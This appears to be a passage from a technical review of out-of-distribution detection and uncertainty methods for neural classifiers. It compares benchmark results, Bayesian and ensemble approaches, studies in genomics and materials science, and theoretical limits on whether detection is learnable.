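More accurate classifiers were not reliably better at OOD detection. Average AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the original recipe's 76.2% (a rank correlation of 0.38), but above that the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Some recipes that raise accuracy also compress the features and narrow the range of the top logits, so ID and OOD inputs overlap more. One example is MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

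SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied widely and were close to their best with the original recipe. GRAM, which compares activation statistics at many layers with those seen in training, had an average rank of 6.54 and lost only 1.7 points of AUROC on average when the recipe changed. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers have fitted methods like SCALE to the one recipe everybody tests on. They recommend GRAM, nearest neighbours or relative Mahalanobis distance for networks trained in unusual ways.

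They also calculated AUROC separately for ID images that the network classified correctly and for those it got wrong.

| Method | Correct ID images against OOD | Misclassified ID images against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

The softmax probability is good at detecting the classifier's mistakes, but it often confuses them with unfamiliar images. Difficult ID images don't interfere with GRAM's detection of unfamiliar ones, although GRAM can't detect mistakes. The softmax score's overall AUROC therefore depends partly on the classifier's accuracy on ID images, so a low AUROC can result from either a weak classifier or a weak detector.

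### Methods that model the weights

OpenOOD's post-hoc comparisons mostly leave out Bayesian networks and ensembles, which require training or sampling additional networks, but the benchmark in *probly* includes them. It fine-tunes a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights for 20 passes over the data with each method, and uses the measure of epistemic uncertainty that the method's inventors recommend. For CIFAR-10, it trains a smaller ResNet-18 from scratch. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three runs.

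| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Variational inference | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
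| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the OpenOOD ones. The far-OOD group here contains only iNaturalist and textures. On those two datasets, the softmax probability averages 0.854 in the figures that Yahiaoui and colleagues collected, compared with 0.779 for the single network here. Both networks are ResNet-50s, but the gap between them is larger than the ensemble's advantage, though it may also reflect the use of different scores.

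Dropout does no better than a single network on ImageNet and does worse on CIFAR-10. Variational inference is worse than a single network in all four columns. The ensemble is better in all four, though on near-OOD ImageNet data the gain is only 0.006. This gain may be small because all the ImageNet models start from the same weights, which could make the ensemble's members too alike. On CIFAR-10, where training starts from scratch, the near-OOD gain is 0.029.

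On ImageNet, temperature scaling, which adjusts a single network with one constant, gives more than half of the ensemble's far-OOD gain and more than all of its near-OOD gain. Comparing an ensemble with an untuned single network may therefore overstate how much the extra networks help.

How one summarizes the ensemble also matters. The credal wrapper represents the members' predictions as a set of possible probability distributions instead of averaging them. If three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, it keeps the range from 0.6 to 0.9, and a wide range counts as high uncertainty. The credal wrapper did better than the ordinary ensemble measure in every column.

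DDU nearly matches the ensemble on CIFAR-10 with a single network, but its near-OOD result on ImageNet is the worst in the table. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, which may be too few to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class, as DDU does.

The order changes again when the task is to find mistakes on ID images. *probly* tests this by having each network decline its most uncertain cases, then averaging its accuracy on the rest as the share of declined cases grows. The ensemble scored 0.935, the single network 0.927 and dropout 0.921. The Laplace approximation, which had matched the ensemble on far-OOD data, scored 0.916.

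### Genomics

Ensembles don't always do best. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) trained networks to predict which of three proteins binds to a stretch of human RNA, then applied them to eight coronavirus genomes. The score was the standard deviation of the predictions, taken over 100 samples for dropout and variational inference and over the ten members for the ensemble. Dropout had an AUROC of 0.89, variational inference 0.87 and the ensemble 0.84.

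Dropout did badly on a second task, in which a small network identified a cell's type from the activity of its genes. The network classified 98–99% of the cells correctly, but the dropout predictions had a median standard deviation of at least 0.14, and their ranking of the cells was almost unrelated to the rankings from the other two methods. Each layer had only ten units and a dropout rate of 0.3. With so few units, the effects of the masks have little opportunity to cancel, as in the earlier example with one weight, so the spread in the predictions may reflect the network's size more than any lack of data.

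Saran and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty rises when training examples become scarce, by cutting the number of training cells of one type from 2,673 to 587. When the variational network predicted that type, its uncertainty rose about 49-fold on average. The ensemble's rose 2.3-fold and dropout's did not change. The researchers conclude that variational inference responds most consistently to gaps in the training data. It was also the hardest method to train. On one version of the protein task, its accuracy was 0.65 in one of five runs and at least 0.92 in the others.

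Dropout and variational inference do worse than the ensemble on ImageNet but better on the virus sequences, so the usual ranking on photographs is a poor guide to the ranking on other data. The study used only one main configuration of each method, so it can't establish a general ranking.

### Materials science

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) ran a much larger test outside photography. They used graph neural networks, which represent a material as atoms linked to their neighbours. The networks predict a number, such as stiffness or refractive index, so they have no classes or softmax. Yu and colleagues split each dataset by a chemical or structural property, for example into carbides and other materials, and treated the smaller group as OOD. Five prediction tasks, four network designs and 15 such splits gave 264 usable settings.

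All 15 unsupervised detectors had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance (0.5). The best detector uses the angle between a material's features and those of its nearest training example. It averaged 0.531 and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of settings. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.513, a normalizing flow on the features 0.520, and a version of ViM without the logits 0.509.

To find out whether the detectors or the features were at fault, Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on the features using the ID and OOD labels, which no real detector has. A linear classifier still averaged only 0.543, with a median of 0.500, although a few settings reached almost 1. In most settings, then, the classifiers could not separate the two groups using the features. This is an example of feature collapse. A chemical formula shows whether a material is a carbide, but a network trained to predict stiffness need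 not keep that information in a form that a detector can use.

In two of the tasks, poor detection is due more to the features than to the detectors, because the gap between the trained classifier and the best detector is below the cutoff set by Yu and colleagues. They describe these tasks as cases where the features contain a signal that existing detectors miss, but that description relies on comparing the classifier with the average detector.

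In 111 of the 264 settings, the network's error was no larger on the OOD materials than on the ID ones. In the other 153, detectors based on distance or density tended to do better where the error had grown more. For a user who cares only about wrong predictions, these missed detections therefore do less harm than the AUROCs suggest, but only a little less. When Yu and colleagues withheld the predictions that a detector flagged first, the best detector achieved 37% of the improvement over random withholding that perfect knowledge of the errors would have given.

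### Language models

Language models need other measures, because two answers can be worded differently and mean the same thing. One such measure in *probly* is semantic entropy. The language model generates several answers to a question, a second model groups those with the same meaning, and the entropy is calculated over the groups. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is 0.80 nats. If all ten mean the same thing, it is zero.

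The software demonstrates semantic entropy without ranking it against other measures, and the classifier results above are little help in judging how it compares. Semantic entropy measures how much the model's own answers disagree. It doesn't account for how familiar the question is, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times to an unfamiliar question gets the lowest possible uncertainty.

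### What distorts the rankings

Tuning on OOD data can make a method look much better than it will be in use. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, Lee and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.967 for ODIN and 0.991 for Mahalanobis distances from several layers. In the OpenOOD results for the same datasets and a somewhat different ResNet, ODIN scores 0.846 and Mahalanobis 0.666, both below the 0.915 of the untuned softmax probability. Lee and colleagues had tuned both methods on SVHN images, which probably explains much of the drop.

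Using a common validation set reduces this problem but still gives some methods more room for tuning. Krumpl and colleagues tuned the detectors' constants on OOD validation images. ODIN had eight possible combinations and GEN, a softmax-based score, had 42, while energy and Mahalanobis distance had nothing to tune. Methods with more constants can therefore benefit more from the OOD examples, although Krumpl and colleagues present the detectors as working without any.

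Yahiaoui and colleagues used no validation data because, they said, their settings hardly affect the results. Their own tests on CIFAR-100 contradict this. Using activations from the last three convolutional layers of each block instead of the final features alone raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.835 to 0.900 but lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 0.796 to 0.771. They ran these tests on the same OOD datasets as the final comparison, so they may still have chosen settings that suit those datasets.

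Benchmarks can also test different implementations of the same method. GRAM is one of the weaker methods in the leaderboard figures, with AUROCs of 0.797 on far-OOD and 0.617 on near-OOD ImageNet data. Krumpl and colleagues found it among the best, but they used a version of the code that follows the original implementation more closely. They also included easier OOD data, so the code may not explain the whole difference.

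Copied figures introduce further errors. The main comparison by Yahiaoui and colleagues lists the same far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet, 0.742, for the multi-layer and single-layer Mahalanobis methods, but their detailed results give 0.675 for the multi-layer method. For SCALE on CIFAR-10, they list AUROCs of 0.987, 0.950 and 0.917 on three of the four far-OOD datasets and an average of 0.864. For that average to be correct, the missing result, on MNIST, would have to be 0.60. The individual figures and the average more likely come from different experiments. Nobody has reproduced the deep hybrid model's perfect scores.

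### Overlap that AUROC hides

A method can also have a fairly high AUROC even when its scores for in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs overlap a lot. In the genomics study, dropout had an AUROC of 0.89, but with the threshold set to flag 5% of human sequences, it flagged only 41% of viral ones. Variational inference flagged 35% and the ensemble 26%. The three methods' FPR95s are therefore about 59%, 65% and 74%.

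Even FPR95 doesn't show how carefully one has to place the threshold. The area under the threshold curve (AUTC) is meant to measure this. One first rescales all the scores to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores more ID-like. For each threshold t, one averages the share of OOD inputs accepted and the share of ID inputs rejected, and then integrates over t. The two integrals reduce to averages of the scores, which gives

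AUTC = ½ (1 − m_ID + m_OOD)

where m_ID and m_OOD are the mean rescaled scores of the two groups. Lower is better, and 0.5 means that the two means are equal.

Suppose one detector gives three ID inputs scores of 1, 0.95 and 0.9 and three OOD inputs scores of 0.1, 0.05 and 0. Another gives the ID inputs 1, 0.52 and 0.51 and the OOD inputs 0.49, 0.48 and 0. Both have an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0, but their AUTCs are 0.05 and 0.32. The second AUTC is higher because that detector avoids errors only if the threshold lies between 0.49 and 0.51, so a slight drift in its scores would cause mistakes.

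AUTC's weakness is that it depends on the scale of the scores. If the first detector's top ID score were 10 instead of 1, rescaling would squeeze the other five scores together and raise its AUTC from 0.05 to 0.305, even though the order of the inputs would not change. Logits, distances and log-densities have very different scales, so AUTC is more useful for examining one detector than for ranking several.

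### Computing costs

The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. The table assumes that an ordinary trained classifier already exists.

| Method | Preparation | Computation per input | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability, maximum logit, energy | None | One forward pass | None |
| ODIN | Tuning two constants | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Two constants |
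| Mahalanobis distance | One pass over the training set | One forward pass and a distance to each class | Class means and covariance |
| Nearest neighbours | One pass over the training set | One forward pass and a search | Training features |
| Flow on the inputs | Training a second network | One pass through each network | Second network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the network has dropout layers | One pass per mask | None |
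| Variational inference | Training a new network, often for longer | One pass per sample | About twice the weights |
| Deep ensemble of M networks | Training M − 1 more networks | M passes | M − 1 more networks |

For post-hoc methods, running the classifier usually takes most of the time. On CIFAR-100, Yahiaoui and colleagues needed 60 seconds to build their bounding boxes, including 46 seconds to run the network on the training images. Processing the whole test set took 4.8 seconds, including 0.8 seconds to calculate the scores.

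Sampling with dropout is much slower than an ensemble at prediction time. Saran and colleagues used 100 passes per input for dropout and 10 for their ensemble, so dropout saves computation overall only while its extra passes take less than training the ensemble's extra networks would. If each pass takes 10 milliseconds and the passes run one after another, dropout needs a second per input and the ensemble a tenth of a second. For a car that has to warn its driver, the ensemble would be the better of the two, even though it takes ten times as much training.

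## Can any of these scores tell whether an input comes from a different distribution?

None of the scores described so far estimates the probability that an input is OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that this explains most of the scores' failures. Scores based on logits measure whether the label is unclear, and feature distances measure how unusual the features are. Bayesian networks and ensembles also measure how much plausible models disagree, while generative models measure whether the density is low. These quantities often change when an input is OOD, but they can also change for other reasons. Li and colleagues therefore think that better scoring rules can't solve the problem.

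### The missing density

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are

p(OOD|x) / p(ID|x) = [p(x|OOD) / p(x|ID)] × [p(OOD) / p(ID)]

Suppose that 1% of inputs are OOD and that an image is 50 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID one. The odds that the image is OOD are 50 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.51, which is a probability of about 34%. We can estimate p(x|ID) from training data, but p(x|OOD) depends on which inputs the system will receive later.

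Li and colleagues give an example in which a less accurate density model detects OOD inputs better. ID inputs come from N(0, 1), OOD inputs come from N(2, 1), and the score is the density under a model N(μ, 1). With μ = 0, the model matches the ID distribution exactly, and the AUROC is 0.855. With μ = −1, the average log-likelihood on ID data falls by half a nat, but the AUROC rises to 0.919. As μ goes to −∞, the AUROC approaches 0.921, the highest that any score can achieve, while the KL divergence from the true ID distribution grows without limit.

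The correct model does worse because it gives −2 and 2 the same score, even though the ID density is about 400 times the OOD density at −2, while the OOD density is about 7 times the ID density at 2. Moving μ to the left helps only because the OOD inputs lie on the right. If they came from N(−2, 1) instead, the model with μ = −1 would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the correct model would still have 0.855. So the example doesn't show that bad density models are generally better at detecting OOD inputs. Someone who doesn't know where the OOD inputs lie has good reason to choose μ = 0.

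A density can also be too detailed for the task. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will typically rate a dog as 100 times less likely than a cat. That is correct, but useless for detecting animals that are neither. For this purpose the model should ignore breeds, but it can't learn that from the data. Using typicality instead of density has the same problem, since someone still has to decide which properties of an input should be typical.

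### What the features leave out

To measure how much information the features contain about whether an input is OOD, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on both ID and OOD features. The features came from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The OOD images came from a texture dataset, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains ImageNet-21K images from classes that don't overlap with ImageNet's. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate ID from OOD inputs. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features, but a nonlinear classifier might do better.

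Their network, trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, classified 95% of test images correctly. But it gave dogs features like those of cats, so Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537 with dogs as OOD data.

Even when the features distinguish ID from OOD inputs, a detector may give that difference too little weight. Li and colleagues projected the ImageNet features onto their leading principal components, the directions in which the combined ID and OOD data vary most, and kept whichever number of components gave the best AUROC. This improved Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But choosing the components required OOD data, and the choice didn't transfer to other OOD datasets. With one transformer, the 32 leading components for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that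 dataset but worsened it on textures and iNaturalist.

They also deliberately degraded the density model by moving the shared covariance of the Gaussians behind Mahalanobis distance step by step towards the identity matrix, which gives every direction equal variance. The fit to ID features got worse at each step, but detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar effect in other networks. The likely reason it gives is that the useful differences often lie in directions with high variance, and Mahalanobis distance shrinks them because it divides by the variance. Suppose one feature has variance 100, 99 others have variance 1, and OOD inputs are shifted by 20 in the first feature. The shift raises the squared Mahalanobis distance by 4 on average, which is 0.28 of its standard deviation on ID data. With the identity matrix in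 place of the covariance matrix, the shift raises the squared distance by 400 on average, or 2.8 standard deviations.

Balachandran's study also shows that some apparent failures come from the benchmark. On a set of scanned documents, one detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The network had trained on memos, the supposedly OOD class, and the data used to fit the detector also included them. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check for this kind of leak flagged only one of 24 standard dataset pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes that flag to the pair's difficulty. Such leaks therefore can't explain most of the failures that Li and colleagues report.

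In 19 settings without the leak, a linear classifier trained with the OOD labels had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. Balachandran's conclusion that the OOD signal is present but not detectable is too strong for some of these settings. On the corrected memo test, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937, compared with 0.985 for the classifier. But when the OOD class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.882 for the classifier.

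### Unclear labels and disagreeing models

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. A classifier should be unsure how to label them, although they come from the training distribution. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images, and scores based on logits separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite error occurs with striped textures, which ImageNet classifiers label so confidently that all the logit scores Li and colleagues tried performed close to chance.

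The same problem appears with text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96% accurate on in-distribution data. When the OOD data were sentence pairs based on image captions, every logit score had an FPR95 of 95–96%, about the same as random scores. For pairs built from questions and Wikipedia text, the FPR95 was 83–88%. The caption result is less worrying because the same three labels apply to captions, so BART's confidence is justified if it labels them correctly.

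Measuring disagreement between models does not fix this. D'Angelo and Henning's example with two hypotheses showed that a posterior can become certain about inputs unlike any in the training data. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that used features from an ImageNet network and a Laplace approximation for its last layer. As they added training images, the posterior narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching that of a single MAP network. More data therefore removed the posterior's advantage, but the experiment doesn't show that the Bayesian network became worse than an ordinary one.

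### Training on outliers

If the missing ingredient is p(x|OOD), one can try to supply it with examples. Outlier Exposure, which rewards equal probabilities for all K classes on outliers, minimizes

E_ID[−log p(y|x)] + α E_out[−(1/K) Σ log p(k|x)]

where the sum runs over the classes and α sets the weight of the outliers. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what an ideal network would learn from this loss:

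p(y|x) = p(ID|x) p(y|x, ID) + (1 − p(ID|x)) / K

SNGP is designed to produce the same mixture of an ordinary prediction and a uniform one. Here p(ID|x) is the probability that x comes from the ID data rather than from the training outliers. The network therefore learns the quantity in Bayes' rule, but only with the distribution of the training outliers as p(x|OOD).

The top probability still mixes this quantity with uncertainty about the label. A blurred photograph that is certainly ID but equally likely to show a cat or a dog gets a top probability of 0.5. If there are ten classes, an image with an obvious label but only a 50% chance of being ID gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the top probability wrongly ranks it as more likely to be ID than the photograph.

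An extra "other" class avoids this confusion. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that in an ideal network, one minus the probability of the extra class equals p(ID|x), which is 1 for the photograph and 0.5 for the other image, and that fine-tuning with the energy loss gives the same ranking in the ideal case. In their experiments, all these methods performed about equally well when trained in the same way, so the choice of outliers may matter more than the choice of loss.

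Li and colleagues tested how far an extra class generalizes. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class, and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. It recognized bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. However, they trained with only two classes of outliers. Kristiadi and colleagues used a shrunken ImageNet for their "none" class, which improved detection on six other datasets.

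Outlier Exposure can also reduce the classifier's accuracy. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without outliers and another with outliers from TIN-597, a set of images from 597 ImageNet classes. The outliers improved detection of most sets of unfamiliar classes, though not of MNIST digits. But accuracy fell by more than 10% under covariate shift, such as added noise or photographs of the same classes from other collections. It also fell on ordinary test images. A network trained to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of unfamiliar photographs may also give them on an unusual picture of a car. In a system that receives many such pictures, this could do more harm than missing some outliers.

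### Larger pretrained models

Pretraining on more varied data can lead a network to learn features that its final task doesn't need. A network that has already learned to tell dogs from cats could recognize a dog as unfamiliar even if its last layer only distinguishes cats from trucks. The table gives the FPR95 that Li and colleagues measured on ImageNet-OOD for networks classifying ImageNet images. DINOv2 networks learn their features from a very large collection of unlabelled images.

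| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% |

This is a large improvement, but the best network still accepts almost half of the OOD images. Its oracle had an AUROC below 0.95, so even these features lacked some information. The best available detector did worse than the oracle, and directions irrelevant to the shift caused much of the gap. An AUROC near 0.95 would be good enough for many uses, so at this scale the harder problem seems to be finding the relevant directions without OOD data.

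Pretraining can also make a test easier if it includes classes that the test treats as new. In a comparison of 54 networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images than other networks of similar accuracy. ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on its classes. This is useful if the same classes turn up in deployment, but it is weaker evidence of how the networks would handle something new.

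### When is detection learnable?

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines what any method could guarantee from ID data alone. It considers a collection of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions. A learner sees samples only from the ID distribution and must produce a rule that labels ID inputs and flags OOD ones. Detection is learnable if, as the number of samples grows, the rule's expected error approaches the best achievable error for every pair in the collection, at the same rate for all pairs.

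The Gaussian example shows why this can be impossible. Suppose ID inputs come from N(0, 1) and half of all inputs are OOD. If the OOD inputs come from N(2, 1), the best rule flags everything above 1 and makes errors on 16% of inputs. If they come from N(−2, 1), the best rule flags everything below −1. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner has to use one rule for both. The best compromise flags everything more than about 1.34 from zero. It makes errors on 22% of inputs in either case, and more ID samples would not reduce that.

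Choosing a threshold also requires knowing how common OOD inputs are. If in-distribution inputs come from N(0, 1) and OOD inputs come from N(2, 1), the best threshold on x is 1 when half of all inputs are OOD and 3.3 when 1% are. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it measures only how well x ranks the inputs, and larger values of x are more likely to be OOD in both cases.

Fang and colleagues prove that no learner can detect OOD inputs for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions, and that overlap between the two is often enough to prevent learning. Ruling out overlap doesn't generally make detection learnable either. For fully connected networks and distributions that don't overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Small digital images meet this condition, since each of their 3,072 values has 256 levels. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ such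 images, so the theorem guarantees little for any realistic training set.

The results are better for far-OOD data. Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour detector eventually succeeds if a minimum distance separates all OOD inputs from all ID inputs and the inputs fill a closed and bounded region. They suspect that some near-OOD problems are not learnable because the distributions overlap.

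Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more positive conclusions by relaxing the definition of learnability so that the number of samples can depend on the unknown distributions, instead of requiring one limit for all of them. If every OOD input is farther than a known distance τ from every possible ID input, the learner can draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept only inputs inside a ball. This method never accepts an OOD input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all ID ones. Detection is also learnable without a minimum distance if the distributions don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

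However, non-overlap alone is not enough, even under the relaxed definition. Garov and Chaudhuri also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that limited complexity of the rules would be enough when a perfect rule exists. They suggest that detectors may work in practice because real datasets have helpful properties, such as a clear gap between ID and OOD data. But the gap has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. If a network gives dogs and cats the same features, there is no gap between them in feature space, however different the photographs are. There may be a gap in pixel space, but the number of balls needed to cover the ID images can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

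### Checking which score works

An imperfect score can still be useful if it separates the kinds of shift that occur in a particular application. *SABRE* (2026) proposes measuring this by testing a pool of detectors on a small labelled sample from the new domain, then giving no weight to any that rank inputs the wrong way round. The method is designed to match the best detector in the pool without knowing in advance which one that is.

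Using a labelled sample to choose a detector is a practical response to the finding that no detector is best everywhere. It also supports part of Li and colleagues' argument, because the sample provides information about OOD inputs that ID data lack. Choosing among a few detectors requires far less of that information than estimating p(x|OOD) over all images. But selection could not help with the hardest source of tissue images in the SABRE tests, because no detector in the pool separated the groups.

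### Label uncertainty and data curation

There is also a more principled case for using label uncertainty. Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, start from how people create datasets such as CIFAR-10. Several annotators label each image, and the image enters the dataset only if they agree. Asked whether a radio is a cat or a dog, annotators can only guess, so they will probably disagree and the radio will be left out. If S annotators independently choose label y with probability p_y, the probability that they fail to agree is

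p(undefined|x) = 1 − Σ p_y^S

If three annotators independently choose cat or dog with probability 0.5 each, the probability that they don't all agree is 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.75. With probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, it is 0.06. High label uncertainty therefore indicates an OOD input if "OOD" means an image without a clear label. Under this definition, a typed 7 given to a classifier of handwritten digits is not OOD, because its label is clear.

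These probabilities describe how annotators would label an input, but a detector has only the classifier's probabilities, which may be very different. A network trained on cats and dogs may give an airplane a 98% probability of being a cat even if annotators would split evenly. In Wang and Aitchison's toy example, a network trained without OOD data was uncertain only in a narrow band between the two classes. The filtering is also imperfect, since many ImageNet photographs have several valid labels.

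The model is more useful for training because it gives outliers a proper likelihood. A Bayesian network can treat each outlier as an image on which the annotators disagreed and update its posterior. Wang and Aitchison tested this with outliers from a scaled-down version of ImageNet. They set the number of annotators in the formula to ten and used an adjustable constant for how common undefined images are. The table gives AUROCs.

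| ID data and OOD data | Bayesian network, no outliers | Outlier Exposure | Bayesian network with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, textures | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.904 | 0.933 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-100, textures | 0.760 | 0.752 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.810 | 0.779 | 0.897 |

The combination did best in every row. But it differs from Outlier Exposure in both the loss and the treatment of the weights, so these figures don't show how much the posterior contributed.

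### Catching wrong predictions

The main concern in a car or a diagnostic system is whether a prediction is wrong, and OOD status is only a proxy for that. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, point out that a network can be right on OOD inputs and wrong on ID ones. When they doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. It is unclear whether such images should count as OOD, but rejecting all of them would discard mostly correct predictions.

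To see how good the proxy could be, they simulated a perfect OOD detector using the true ID and OOD labels. They tested it with two networks on 27 OOD datasets, which contained new classes, altered images or images designed to fool the network. In most tests with new classes, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the networks' errors, because those errors were on ID images. It missed more under covariate shift, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

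These figures depend heavily on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a network is 94% accurate on 10,000 ID images, so it makes 600 errors. If it also receives 10,000 images of new classes, it gets all of them wrong, and a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. With only 100 images of new classes, the detector catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. Even a perfect OOD detector would miss most errors in a system that rarely receives images of new classes.

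The best method can also depend on whether the aim is to detect OOD inputs or to catch errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors and found that they ranked differently on the two tasks. In an extreme case, Krumpl and colleagues found that GRAM separated OOD images from ID ones well but was no better than chance at finding mistakes on ID images. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) therefore calls for evaluating a system on both kinds of failure together. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns camera-based aircraft landing systems, likewise distinguishes monitoring for OOD inputs from monitoring for inputs the model can't handle.

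If every prediction on an OOD input is wrong, as with new classes, the probability that the predicted label is right is

p(ID|x) × max p(y|x, ID)

For an airplane with a 10% chance of being ID and a 98% probability of "cat" if it is, the product is 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. For a blurred photograph that is certainly ID but equally likely to be a cat or a dog, it is 0.5. A cautious system might refer both to a person. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that an ideal classifier with an extra "other" class gives this product as the largest probability among its ordinary classes. They point out that it is the right score for catching errors of this kind, though not the best for OOD detection. An ordinary classifier estimates only the second factor. Under covariate shift the product is too pessimistic, because the network may still label an OOD input correctly.
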